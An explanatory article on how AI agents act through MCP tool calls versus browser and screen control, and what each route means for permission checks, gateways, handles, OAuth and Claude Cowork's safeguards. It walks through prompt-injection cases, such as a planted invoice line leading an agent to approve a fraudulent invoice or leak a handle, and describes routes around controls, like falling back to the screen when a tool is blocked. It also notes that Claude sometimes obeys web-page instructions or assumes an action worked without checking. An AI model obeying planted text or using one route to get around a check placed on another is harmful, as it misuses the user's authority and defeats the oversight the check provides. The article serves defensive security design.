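# How AI agents choose between tool calls and screen control, and what the choice does to security

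## How an agent acts through tools and through the screen

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can write text and also act in other programs, such as by searching a mailbox, editing a file, or booking a train. It does this mainly in two ways. With a tool call, the model picks a named operation from a list and fills in its arguments, much as a programmer calls a function. With screen control, also called computer use or graphical user interface (GUI) control, the model receives pictures of the screen and responds with mouse movements and keystrokes.

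An agent can do many jobs through either a tool call or the screen. For example, an accounting program may offer other software an operation for approving invoices and give human users an "Approve" button. The ledger entry is the same whichever the agent uses. The two methods differ in how much anyone can know about the action before it happens, which limits how good a permission check can be.

### The agent loop

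Around every agent sits a host: the application that runs the model, holds the user's permissions and connects to the tools. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The host sends the model the user's request together with a list of tools. Each tool comes with a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which lays down the arguments the tool accepts.
2. The model answers with text, or with a structured request that names a tool and gives values for its arguments.
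3. The host carries out the request, or hands it to a program that can.
4. The host adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model, which proposes the next step.

The loop stops when the model answers without asking for a tool, or when the host reaches a limit on the number of turns.

When a model uses a tool, it writes a request and ordinary code carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Saying that a model "opened the browser" or "deleted the file" is therefore misleading shorthand. For most tools, the code belongs to the developer; for a few, such as web search, it runs on Anthropic's servers. The model receives the tool's schema and, afterwards, the result, but never the code behind the tool.

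The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to other software. The protocol only carries the model's request from an MCP client, which is part of the host, to an MCP server, which performs the operation, and carries the result back. The MCP specification lets the model decide when to call a tool, and recommends that a human always be able to refuse the call.

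Every action the agent proposes passes through ordinary software before it is carried out, so there is always a place to add a check. The loop also has a weakness, which is that everything the agent reads, including text written by strangers, goes into the same input as the user's request.

### One invoice, three routes

Suppose that a user asks her agent to approve invoice 4471, for 1,250 euros, from a printing firm. (The case is made up, and so are the names and numbers in it.)

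If the accounting service has an MCP server, the agent can call a tool such as `approve_invoice`. If the service has a website, the agent can open the page in a browser and press the approve button. The browser then sends the site an HTTP request, the kind of message browsers use to fetch pages and submit forms. If the accounting program is an old desktop application with neither, the agent can look at a screenshot, find the button and click it.

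| Route | What an observer sees | What the observer still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | `approve_invoice`, invoice 4471, amount 1,250 euros | Whether the server's code does what the name suggests |
| Browser | HTTP request: method POST, address `/invoices/4471/approve` | The amount, unless the observer also reads the body of the request |
| Screen control | Left click at (912, 644) | Which button, which invoice, what effect |

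With the tool call, the host can stop and show the user the operation, the invoice and the amount before anything leaves her machine, as the MCP specification advises. A rule such as "up to 2,000 euros without asking" is easy to write because the amount is a separate field.

The HTTP request is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes an optional function that lists the method, address and status of each request a page has made. How much the list reveals depends on the site. The address in the table identifies both the invoice and the action, but some sites send every change to a single address and put the details in the request body.

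Nobody can tell what a click will do from the click alone. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the effect depends on event handlers, the pieces of code inside an application that are attached to its buttons and fields. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that window layout, timing, keyboard focus, passing notifications and hidden application state can also change what a click does. If a new invoice arrives after the agent takes a screenshot and pushes the list down by a row, a click at the same coordinates may approve a different invoice.

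If a host asks the user "Allow a click at (912, 644)?", the coordinates don't help her decide. To ask a useful question, the host must first infer the click's purpose from the screenshot, and it may infer wrongly. If the screen shows a website, the click will also trigger an HTTP request that a network monitor could inspect, but the host must allow or block the click before that request exists.

### What a screen action looks like

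A screen action is also a structured request, but it names a mouse movement or a keystroke rather than an operation in the accounting program. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documents 17 such actions, including `screenshot`, `left_click`, `type`, `scroll` and `zoom`. A left click normally comes with a pair of coordinates, such as `[640, 60]`, measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. If the host shrank the screenshot before sending it, the host must scale the coordinates back up, or every click will land in the wrong place. Logged coordinates are of little use to an auditor unless the host also kept the screenshots.

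The model can also propose several actions at once, which Anthropic calls a batch. In the documented example, the model asks to click at (640, 60), type "pictures of cats" and take a screenshot. The host runs the actions in order. If one fails, the host skips the rest and reports to the model which actions ran and which did not. Order matters because the typing action doesn't specify a field, so the text goes wherever the previous click put the keyboard focus.

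Batches save time, but the model does not see the screen between actions. In the invoice case, a single batch could select a row, press "Approve" and press "Yes" in the dialog that follows. Because one batch can finish a job of several steps, Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to place it before each action. The company also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing the model to take a screenshot after every step and judge the outcome.

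### Accessibility trees

An agent can also act through the accessibility tree, a middle form between the named operation and the bare coordinate. Operating systems and browsers keep this structured description of what is on the screen, originally for screen readers, which read a display aloud to blind people. The tree separates what an element is from where the program draws it. According to *Tactile* (2026), which builds a layer for screen-controlling agents on top of the tree, an element may expose its role (button, text field), a readable name, its state (enabled, selected), the actions it supports and its position.

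An agent that reads the tree receives lines such as `textbox "Search docs" [ref_3]`, an example from Anthropic's documentation, and can then click on `ref_3` without giving a position. Playwright, a widely used browser automation library, works the same way. Its snapshot lists a "Submit" button with the reference `e12`, and the click command then uses `e12` to identify the button. Some elements also support a native "press" action, which the agent can invoke without simulating a mouse click.

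In the invoice example, the observer would now see a click on a button called "Approve" instead of a click at (912, 644). This is much more informative, but the observer still can't tell which invoice the button belongs to or what its handler does. The label could also be false, since the page's author chose it.

References also make it easier to catch a changed page. A click at a coordinate lands on whatever is there, even if the page has moved, but a reference goes out of date when the tab navigates elsewhere or the page changes materially. Anthropic tells developers to return an error when this happens, and the model then reads the page again. A tree also often takes less processing than a screenshot.

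An agent can use the tree only for elements that the program puts into it. Drawing surfaces, remote desktops and some long lists that load as the user scrolls often have no usable entry, so the agent must go back to pictures and coordinates for them. Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse* page recommends references for most web applications, because they are more reliable, and the mouse only where the tree does not expose the element.

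### Routes and hybrid agents

A route is the way an agent performs an operation: a tool call, a shell command (a line of text that the operating system executes), the browser, or screen control. The routing decision is the choice of route for a task or for a single step in it. It is unrelated to network routing, which sends a request to a server. A hybrid agent can use both tool calls and screen control within one task. *ASIL* (2026), which proposes replacing screenshots and clicks with structured actions, lists UFO2 among earlier hybrid systems.

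Gong and colleagues explain why an agent would combine tool calls, shell commands and screen control. Tool calls are predictable and efficient, but they cover only operations that someone has built a tool for. Shell commands can do much more, though they risk letting an attacker insert a command into the text that the system executes. Screen control works with nearly any program that has a window, including old ones. However, it is slow because every action needs another run of the model, and they say it often fails on tasks with many steps.

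It seems natural to use tools where they exist and the screen for the rest. Some products fix such an order in advance, while others leave the choice to the model, and Anthropic lists tool selection among the things Claude may get wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also recommends using tools first, provided that the system applies the same policy on both routes. Otherwise the fallback "becomes a path around controls". For example, if the host caps the approval tool at 2,000 euros but puts no cap on the button, an agent refused by the tool can still approve the larger invoice on the screen, even without an attacker's help.

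### Five terms from computer security

In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants text in content the agent reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The printing firm's invoice, for example, might contain a line asking the agent to approve a second invoice. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows instructions on a web page even when they conflict with the user's. The company has trained its models to resist these injections and runs classifiers on what the browser returns, but it still tells developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data and actions.

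An agent that obeys such a line is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* introduced the name with the nearly true story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, as the destination for his debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, but no way to specify which it was using.

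Least privilege limits the damage from such mistakes. In their 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Gong and colleagues observe that agents commonly break this rule because they hold permissions comparable to the user's own. An agent that needs to approve one invoice can usually approve them all. For tasks that require a login, Anthropic suggests a separate account with few rights.

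Complete mediation is the principle that every access to a protected thing must pass a permission check. Saltzer and Schroeder called it the primary underpinning of a protection system, and it fails if even one route lacks the check. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026) describes a mild case in BookStack, a program for shared documentation, where only the graphical interface has a function for restoring an earlier version of a page. An agent produced the restored page anyway, through ordinary editing calls. It was using an administrator's credentials and did not gain unauthorized access, so the paper treats the case as a structural risk and gives no rate. But a designer who had relied on the lack of a restore call to keep agents from restoring pages would have had no protection.

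The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. Gong and colleagues report that their defence, CSAgent, blocked more than 99.36 percent of attacks across three sets of tests, one each for agents that use the command line, tool calls and the screen. If every attack that got past the defence reached its goal, the attack success rate was below 0.64 percent. The defence also lowered the agents' usefulness by 9.33 percent and added 6.83 percent to their running time. The success rate applies to the attacks tested, and an attacker who has studied the defence may succeed more often.

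## How the Model Context Protocol carries a tool call

Without a shared format for tool calls, the makers of every host would have to write separate code for every service. With MCP, the accounting company in the invoice example can write one server, and any host that supports the protocol can use it. MCP takes some inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, which lets different code editors use the same server for a programming language.

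In December 2025, about a year after introducing MCP, Anthropic transferred it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Each revision's name is a date. The current revision, 2026-07-28, replaced 2025-11-25.

According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) release post of July 2026, the main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers, are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. The TypeScript and Python kits have each passed a billion downloads in total. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads have risen fourfold this year and that Claude's directory of connectors, the ready-made integrations for services such as mail and calendars, lists over 950 servers. Automated build systems download the same library many times, so download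 counts are a better measure of growth than of how many people use MCP.

### Hosts, servers and transports

A host can run several MCP clients at once. According to the Model Context Protocol architecture page, the host controls which connections are allowed and enforces security policies and consent rules. Servers can offer tools, resources (data such as files) and prompts (templates for messages).

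MCP has two standard transports, or ways of moving messages between client and server. With STDIO, the host starts the server as a program on the user's computer and exchanges text with it through standard input and output. With Streamable HTTP, the server runs independently, usually on another machine, and accepts requests at a single web address. Both transports use the same message format, JSON-RPC. Each request names a method and has an ID, which the reply repeats.

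### One call from start to finish

To approve invoice 4471, the client first requests the accounting server's list of tools with `tools/list`. The server returns each tool's name, description and argument schema. It may also include a result schema and annotations, which are hints about how the tool behaves. The list can depend on the user's access rights, so the server can omit `approve_invoice` for a clerk who may not approve invoices. The server must still refuse the call if the client sends it anyway.

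The host puts this list into the model's input. The model chooses a tool based on the descriptions, so whoever writes them can influence the choice, and tool poisoning exploits this. The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Suppose that the model picks `approve_invoice` and fills in the arguments. Showing the user the arguments before sending them matters because a misled model could put private data into one and so hand the data to the server. If she agrees, the client sends a request like this one:

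```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer (the user's access token)
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: approve_invoice
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "approve_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice": 4471, "amount_eur": 1250 },
    "_meta": {
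      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "InvoiceHost", "version": "2.1"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the gap are HTTP headers, and everything below it is the body.

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `POST /mcp` | The single address to which the client sends every request |
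| `Authorization` | The token that shows on whose behalf the client is calling |
| `Accept`, `Content-Type` | The client sends JSON, a text format for structured data, and can receive either one JSON object or a stream of messages |
| `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` | Copies of the method and the tool name in the body |
| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | The revision in use, which must match the version in `_meta` |
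| `jsonrpc`, `id` | The version of the message format, and the number that links the reply to this request |
| `method` | The kind of request, here a tool call |
| `name`, `arguments` | The tool and the values the model chose for it |
| `_meta` | The revision again, the client's name, and the optional features it supports, here `elicitation`, which means putting a question to the user |

The server checks the arguments and the user's rights, then approves the invoice. Its reply contains text for the model, such as "Invoice 4471 approved", and often the same result as structured data. If the server published a schema for its results, the client should check the reply against it. This check catches a missing field or a word where a number belongs, but not a false statement in the correct format. The host adds the result to the model's input, and the loop continues.

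MCP separates two kinds of failure. If the tool does not exist or the request is malformed, the server returns a protocol error, which the model can seldom fix. If the request is well formed but contains, for example, a wrong invoice number, the server returns an ordinary result marked as an error, with an explanation. The host should pass that explanation to the model so that it can try again.

If the connection drops during a reply, the new revision doesn't let the client resume it, so the client must send the request again with a new ID. The first request may already have approved the invoice, and the server can't recognise the repeat by its ID. For operations such as payments, a careful developer will therefore have the server check whether it has already carried out the operation.

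### From sessions to handles

Under the 2025-11-25 version of the protocol, the client had to send an `initialize` request before it could call a tool. The client and server used this exchange to agree on a protocol version and optional features. The server then returned a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request, according to the Model Context Protocol post on the 2026 release candidate.

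Session IDs were a problem for large services, which run many copies of a server behind a load balancer, a program that distributes requests among them. Each ID tied a client to the copy that had issued it, so operators had to route the client back to that copy or give all the copies shared storage. In the 2026-07-28 revision, every request carries its own protocol version and feature list, so any copy can answer it. The protocol is now stateless, meaning that a server can understand each request without remembering earlier ones. A client can still request a server's features in advance with `server/discover`.

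A second reason for removing sessions was that nobody could tell how long one would last, according to *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed them. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call. Most desktop programs kept one from launch until the user closed the program, and web clients usually opened one per page load. A server that stored a shopping basket in the session might lose it between two calls or share it among all of a user's conversations.

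Few servers depended on sessions. Alexander reports an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, in which a language model classified the code. Ninety percent never referred to the session ID, and 2.5 percent used it to store application data. The survey left out private company servers, where the share could be different.

A server that needs to keep state between calls now returns a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Suppose the accounting server lets an agent collect invoices into a payment run. A tool called `create_payment_run` returns `run_8c2f`, and the model includes `run_8c2f` each time it adds an invoice. The protocol has no special type for handles, and the client can't distinguish one from any other string.

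Handles also let an agent decide what to share. A lead agent can give several subagents the same payment run while each opens its own browser. With sessions, the subagents would have had to share both the payment run and the browser, or share neither.

The drawback is that the model has to copy the handle correctly and keep it. Hosts often summarise long conversations to save space, and a summary may leave the handle out. Alexander replies that models already carry file paths and similar identifiers reliably, and that a summary that drops tool results would also lose track of what was in a session. This is a fair reply about memory, but handles also raise a security question because they appear in places where session IDs did not.

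### Tool lists that clients can cache

When the protocol had sessions, a server could return a different tool list in each one, so a cautious client had to fetch the list again for each session. With 20 subagents and 10 servers, that meant 200 requests. Under the new revision, the list can't depend on the connection, so the lead agent can fetch 10 lists and pass them to the subagents.

Each list now comes with two fields that control caching. `ttlMs` is how long, in milliseconds, the client may treat the list as fresh; a value of 300,000 means five minutes. `cacheScope` determines whether shared caches between the server and the client may store the list for everyone. A server that tailors its list to each user's rights should mark it private, or one user may receive another's list. Servers should also return their tools in a fixed order so that model providers can reuse earlier processing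 of the same input.

The revision forbids servers from changing the tool list as a side effect of another call. Previously, a database server could offer only `connect_database` at first and reveal `query` once the agent had connected. Now it lists both from the start, and `query` takes a connection handle as an argument, so a user or auditor can see all the tools in advance. The list may still change over time, for instance when a developer updates the server, so a description that a user approves today may be different next week. One defence, discussed with COBRA, is to record a hash (a short fingerprint) of each approved description.

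### Asking the user in the middle of a call

Sometimes a server cannot finish a tool call without input from the user. The accounting server might find that invoice 4471 resembles one the company paid last week and need the user to confirm that it isn't a duplicate. In earlier revisions of the protocol, the server sent its own request to the client while the original call was still waiting. The connection had to stay open, and the answer had to reach the same copy of the server that sent the request.

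Roth and McCaffrey (2026), in *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, proposed a method that needs neither shared storage nor a load balancer that remembers clients. It works in four steps:

1. The server ends the first call with a result of the type `input_required`. The result contains the question and, if the server wants, a piece of text called `requestState`, in which it can store what it has worked out so far.
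2. The host puts the question to the user.
3. The client repeats the original call with a new ID, the answer and an unchanged copy of `requestState`.
4. Any copy of the server can read the repeated request and complete it.

Supabase, a database company, ran its MCP server without sessions, which made it hard to ask such questions. In the release post, its head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, says the company's tools can now ask for confirmation of a new project's price or of a query that would delete data. The Agentic AI Foundation also points to a benefit for auditors, who can trace every question back to something a user or agent started, because a server can ask only while it is handling a client's request.

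The server has to trust the host about the confirmation, because the repeated request contains no proof that a person saw the question. A badly written host could let the model answer. The `requestState` text also passes through the client between the two calls. If the server stores anything important in it, such as the amount it has already checked, it needs a way to detect changes, for example a digital signature.

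### Features on their way out

The Model Context Protocol changelog deprecates three features, which still work but should not be used in new software. Roots let a client tell the server which folders to work in. Sampling let a server ask the host's model to write text for it. Logging sent the server's diagnostic messages through the protocol. Developers should now pass folders as arguments, contact a model provider directly, and use ordinary logging tools. An older HTTP transport is deprecated too. Deprecated features stay in the protocol for at least twelve months, so hosts will have to handle both old and new behaviour during that time. The protocol removed sessions without this grace period, so a server that still needs them has to stay on an older revision.

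### Authorization

For remote servers, MCP builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one application access to her account at another service without revealing her password. The user logs in at an authorization server and approves the access. The authorization server then sends a short-lived code through her browser to the client, which exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to its requests.

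A client that connects to many MCP servers also deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker may control one of them. The 2026 Model Context Protocol security guidance describes a mix-up attack, in which the client receives a code from an honest authorization server but sends it to the attacker's. The attack works because the client does not check that the server it sends the code to is the one that issued it.

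The new revision of the Model Context Protocol adds a check on which authorization server sent a response. The server should include its identifier, called the issuer, in the response. Before the client exchanges the authorization code, it must compare this issuer with the one it recorded at the start, and stop if they differ. Servers are not required to send the issuer, though, and the client can't make the comparison without it. The proposal behind the change allows for requiring servers to send the issuer later.

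The revision also binds client credentials, which identify the host application rather than the user, to the authorization server that issued them. A client must store the credentials under that server's name, must never present them to a different authorization server, and must register again if an MCP server switches to a new one. Until now, clients usually registered through Dynamic Client Registration, signing themselves up with each authorization server on first contact. The preferred method is now for the client to publish a document about itself at a web address, where authorization servers can look it up.

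MCP servers that act as go-betweens for another company's service can become confused deputies, like the compiler in Hardy's story. The Model Context Protocol security guidance describes a go-between that presents the same identity to the other service for all its clients. Once a user has approved that identity, a cookie in her browser records her consent, so the other service may not ask her again when a malicious client makes a request. The vulnerability arises because the go-between doesn't check that she consented to that particular client.

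These rules determine who gets a token. They don't protect against a model that follows planted instructions, because the user's own client sends the model's request with a valid token.

### When the header and the body disagree

Many companies place a gateway between their agents and their MCP servers to inspect requests and forward only those it permits. Before this revision, the tool's name was only in the body, so the gateway had to decrypt and parse every message to find it. The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers now repeat this information, so gateways and load balancers can read it without parsing the body. According to the MCP proposal that introduced them, all major load balancers can already route on headers.

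Each request therefore names the operation twice, once in the header, which a gateway can read, and once in the body, which the server executes. Suppose a company allows its agents to call `list_invoices` but blocks `approve_invoice`, and its gateway reads only the header.

| `Mcp-Name` header | Tool in the body | Gateway | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_invoices` | `list_invoices` | Forwards | Lists the invoices |
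| `approve_invoice` | `approve_invoice` | Blocks | Receives nothing |
| `approve_invoice` | `list_invoices` | Blocks | Receives nothing |
| `list_invoices` | `approve_invoice` | Forwards | Must reject the request; without the check, it approves the invoice |

In the last row, the gateway has authorized one operation and the server is about to perform another. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the specification page for this transport, therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the headers with it. If they differ, or if a required header is missing, the server must return HTTP status 400 with error code -32020 (`HeaderMismatch`). An attacker could also use the same kind of mismatch to send a request to a less secure region or charge it to another customer's usage limit.

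The gateway relies on the server to refuse requests with false headers. *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*, a post by the network security vendor Tigera, says a gateway can therefore safely block a request based on the header alone, because the request is either forbidden or has a false header that the server would refuse anyway. Before allowing a sensitive operation, the gateway should read the body as well. This gives up some of the speed that the headers were meant to bring, but only for operations where a mistake would be serious.

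Older revisions require no comparison. A gateway that enforces rules on the headers should therefore check `MCP-Protocol-Version` first and reject requests that omit it or give an earlier revision. Otherwise, a client could avoid the comparison by using an older revision that the server still supports.

The tool's name is often not enough to decide whether to allow a call. A rule such as "up to 2,000 euros without asking" also depends on the amount, which is among the arguments. A server can mark an argument in the tool's schema so that clients copy it into its own header, such as `Mcp-Param-Amount`. MCP allows this for text, true-or-false values and whole numbers, but not for the schema type that permits decimals, so an invoice for 1,250.50 euros would have to appear as 125,050 cents. Developers should not mark passwords or personal data, since every machine that handles the request can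 read the headers.

A matching header proves only that the request's header and body agree. According to the proposal, the header values come from the tool call's arguments, which a language model or a malicious client may have influenced. If planted text leads the model to approve a fraudulent invoice, an honest client writes `approve_invoice` in both the header and the body, and the comparison succeeds. The server still has to check that the user is allowed to approve that invoice, and someone has to confirm that the user wants to approve it.

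### Who has to do the checking

Kale (2026), who builds agent systems that use MCP, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moves security work from the protocol to the people who build on it. Because the revision removes sessions, he writes, a company has to inspect every request instead of concentrating on the start of a session, and each developer has to validate handles. Backslash Security, a vendor, similarly expects handle hijacking to replace session hijacking. A session ID travelled in a header that the model never read, whereas a handle is part of the conversation.

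A misled model can now reveal a handle such as `run_8c2f`. For example, an invoice could contain an instruction to copy the handle into a comment that the printing firm can read. Under the old revision, the model could not have revealed the session ID because it did not have it. Alexander accepts that handles will end up in chat logs, in instructions to subagents and on other people's screens.

Whether the handle gives an attacker access depends on the server. If the server requires users to log in and checks on every call that this user may use this payment run, it refuses the attacker because the attacker's own token does not match. The handle is then only a name, like the address of a private online document. If the server has no login, anyone with the handle has access until it expires. Alexander recommends making such handles from at least 128 random bits, so that nobody can guess them,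 and giving them a short life. Kale's term "stolen credential" fits servers that have no login or whose developers left out the check, but not servers that follow the guidance.

Kale also gives the old protocol too much credit. Alexander notes that the session manager in the official Python kit found a session by its ID alone, without checking who had opened it, so any other logged-in user who obtained the ID could take over the session. The Model Context Protocol specification states that MCP cannot enforce its principles of consent and access control by itself. Most of the duties Kale describes already belonged to developers before July 2026, though many may not have noticed.

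Still, developers now have more places to make a mistake. A kit can manage sessions once for all its users, and a fix to the Python session manager would have protected every server that used it. But a handle is an ordinary argument, so the developer must add the check to every tool that accepts one. If a server has twelve such tools and one lacks the check, complete mediation has failed. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that handles improve visibility, because an auditor can now see in the log which payment run the agent used.

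An ownership check also doesn't catch a handle that belongs to the user but is the wrong one. The user may have two payment runs, one for this week and one that goes out tonight. If planted text causes the model to add the invoice to tonight's run, the server proceeds because she owns that run and may use its handle. To catch the error, the host would have to ask her which run she meant.

### The dispute over local servers

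Tokens, gateways and headers apply to remote servers. With STDIO, the host uses a command from its settings to start the server as a program on the user's computer. The program normally runs with the user's rights, so it can read the user's files even if the model never calls one of its tools.

In April 2026 the software security company OX Security reported a design flaw in the STDIO transport. According to Kale's summary of the report, the flaw put as many as 200,000 servers at risk. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and that starting a local server requires the user's permission.

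Both sides agree that STDIO is meant to run commands. They disagree about who is responsible when a command comes from someone other than the user. If she types the command herself, MCP gives her no power that she lacked before. But if a host accepts commands from a website, a shared project file or a model's output, an outsider may decide what runs on her computer. Asking for her permission protects her only if the host shows her the actual command and she understands it. Anthropic's answer is reasonable for a programmer who installs a server deliberately, but much weaker for somebody who clicks "Add" in a product that hides the command, and the protocol cannot distinguish the two cases.

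OX's figure is an upper estimate of exposure and does not measure how many servers have been attacked. Kale also cites a scan by the company Censys, which found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April. The scan cannot establish the true exposure, because a server that uses only STDIO does not listen on the network and would not appear in it.

In May, the US National Security Agency's artificial intelligence security centre published guidance on MCP that, according to Kale, warned that adoption had outpaced the protocol's security model. Despite the dispute, the July revision keeps STDIO, and its changelog lists no change to how a host starts a local server. Hosts therefore remain responsible for the permission prompt and any sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach.

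### What MCP does not define

The MCP specification covers tool calls in detail but has no rules for screen control. A server can describe a tool called `approve_invoice`, but the protocol has no field for recording that the "Approve" button on the company's website does the same thing. It also has no field for stating which of the two an agent should prefer, or whether a refusal of one also applies to the other.

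A gateway also has this limitation. If an agent presses the website's button after the gateway has blocked `approve_invoice`, the request goes from the browser to the website and never reaches the gateway.

Tool calls and screen control can overlap, because an MCP server can provide control of a browser. The agent sends a tool call whose operation is "click" and whose argument is a reference such as `e12`. Even if the header matches the body and the token is valid, the gateway can't detect that the click will approve an invoice. To apply one rule to both routes, the host itself has to determine that the click has the same effect as a direct tool call to approve the invoice. The host's developers also decide which route the agent tries first, or leave that choice to the model.

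## Claude Cowork's fixed order of connector, browser and screen

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for research, spreadsheets and other office work. It runs on Anthropic's servers and uses the Claude Desktop app to reach the folders, browser and programs on the user's computer. Anthropic has published the order in which Cowork tries connectors, the browser and the screen, and the safeguards on each.

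### The order and Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* sets out three steps:

1. If the user has a connector for the service, such as Gmail, Slack or Microsoft 365, Claude uses it.
2. If she has none, Claude may work on the service's website, either in a browser built into the desktop app or in her own Chrome through an extension called Claude in Chrome.
3. If neither will do, Claude takes screenshots, then clicks and types in the programs on her desktop.

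Anthropic gives speed and reliability as the reasons for this order. Fetching messages through the Slack connector takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. Anthropic does not present the order as a security measure, although users and administrators can control connectors more closely than browser or screen use.

According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, adds shell commands to the order, after connectors and before the browser, and uses screen control only for things that nothing else can reach, such as hardware control panels. *Work in desktop apps*, from another vendor, OpenWork, similarly advises users to choose a dedicated connection where an app provides one, and the built-in browser for websites.

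Cowork's order is only a default. Anthropic says that Claude "typically prioritizes the fastest method". In Claude Code, software enforces part of the order. Each type of program has one of three levels of screen control, which the user can't change. Claude can view browsers but not click or type in them, so it would have to use the browser extension to act on a web page. In terminals and code editors it can click and scroll but not type, and it has full control of most other programs. Anthropic's guide to screen control in Cowork doesn't mention these levels, and Cowork treats some programs differently. For example, it blocks trading platforms by default, while Claude Code lets Claude view them.

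### From one tool to a whole application

With a connector, permission can cover a single operation. Anthropic says that the connector inherits the user's rights in the service, and that an organisation's administrator can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", so that Claude can, for example, search email but not send it. In the invoice example, the administrator could let Claude list invoices freely and require approval for every call to `approve_invoice`.

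In the browser, the user gives Claude permission by website. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* states that Claude asks before it acts on a site for the first time. If the user always allows actions on the accounting site, that permission covers both the page that lists the invoices and the button that approves them. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three actions that still need her explicit approval: downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information, and granting authorizations. Approving an invoice isn't clearly any of these.

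Classifiers, programs that sort inputs into safe and suspicious, also protect the browser. One checks incoming content for planted instructions, and another checks each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports an attack success rate below 0.08 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer the newest model. The company ran the test itself, using attack techniques already known to work. The checks depend on the user's settings. The page on the built-in browser says that safety checks cover every action, but the permissions guide warns that nothing checks Claude's actions automatically once the user selects "Skip all approvals".

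The choice of browser affects how much an attacker could gain. Claude in Chrome uses the accounts the user is already signed in to. The built-in browser starts without her logins, although she can import them site by site. Anything she signs in to there stays available in later sessions. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* suggests the built-in browser for jobs such as collecting a month's invoices from a supplier's website, which requires a login for that site but no access to the user's mail or bank.

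With screen control, the user grants permission for each application. Claude asks before using a program for the first time, and the software denies every request for a program on the user's blocklist. But once she has approved the accounting program, Claude needs no separate permission to click its "Approve" button. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that Claude clicks and types "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools".

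The same guide contrasts screen control with running code. Claude's code runs in a temporary environment that cannot reach the user's network and that Anthropic removes after the session. Screen control has no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications, so a mistaken click changes the real ledger. Claude also sees everything visible in its screenshots, which may include other people's data unrelated to the task.

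### A click that opens another program

Anthropic documents a case in which a click in an application the user has allowed can affect one she has not. Suppose she has allowed Claude to use her mail program but not Chrome, and Claude clicks a link in an email that opens in Chrome. Anthropic says it can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening.

The permission check depends on which program receives the click, and the mail program was allowed to receive it. The mail program then passes the address to the operating system, which starts the browser to open it. Claude's host has no check between those two steps. A blocklist has the same gap. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code, Claude can't interact with a denied application directly but may still affect it through an allowed one.

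Opening a page can trigger an action. The browser may send the user's login cookies with the request, and some services let people confirm a decision by following an emailed link. If the accounting service worked this way, Claude's click in the mail program could approve invoice 4471 through a browser it had no permission to use. This is hypothetical, and Anthropic reports no such incident. It would also depend on a poorly designed service, since a well-designed one would require confirmation on the page.

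### What software enforces and what training encourages

Some of these protections hold whatever the model decides, and others depend on its judgement.

| Protection | What it rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Settings on a connector's tools | Software | Covers only that connector |
| Permission for each application, and the blocklist | Software | Covers the program that receives the click, not what that program does next |
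| Scans for prompt injection | A detector that runs alongside the model | Can miss an unfamiliar attack |
| Safety review in "Automatically approve" mode | Claude's assessment of each action | Can misjudge, and the user can turn it off |
| Avoiding money transfers, deletions and sensitive data on the screen | Training and instructions | The model may not comply |

According to Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), the detector for screen control works on the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing its input. The detector does not need the model's cooperation, so it can still trigger after the model has accepted a planted instruction. But its result is a statistical estimate, whereas a blocklist gives the same answer every time.

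Anthropic has trained Claude to avoid transferring funds, modifying or deleting files and entering sensitive data when it controls the screen. The company says these limits are imperfect and tells users to block sensitive applications rather than rely on them. It also advises against giving Claude access to banking or healthcare programs.

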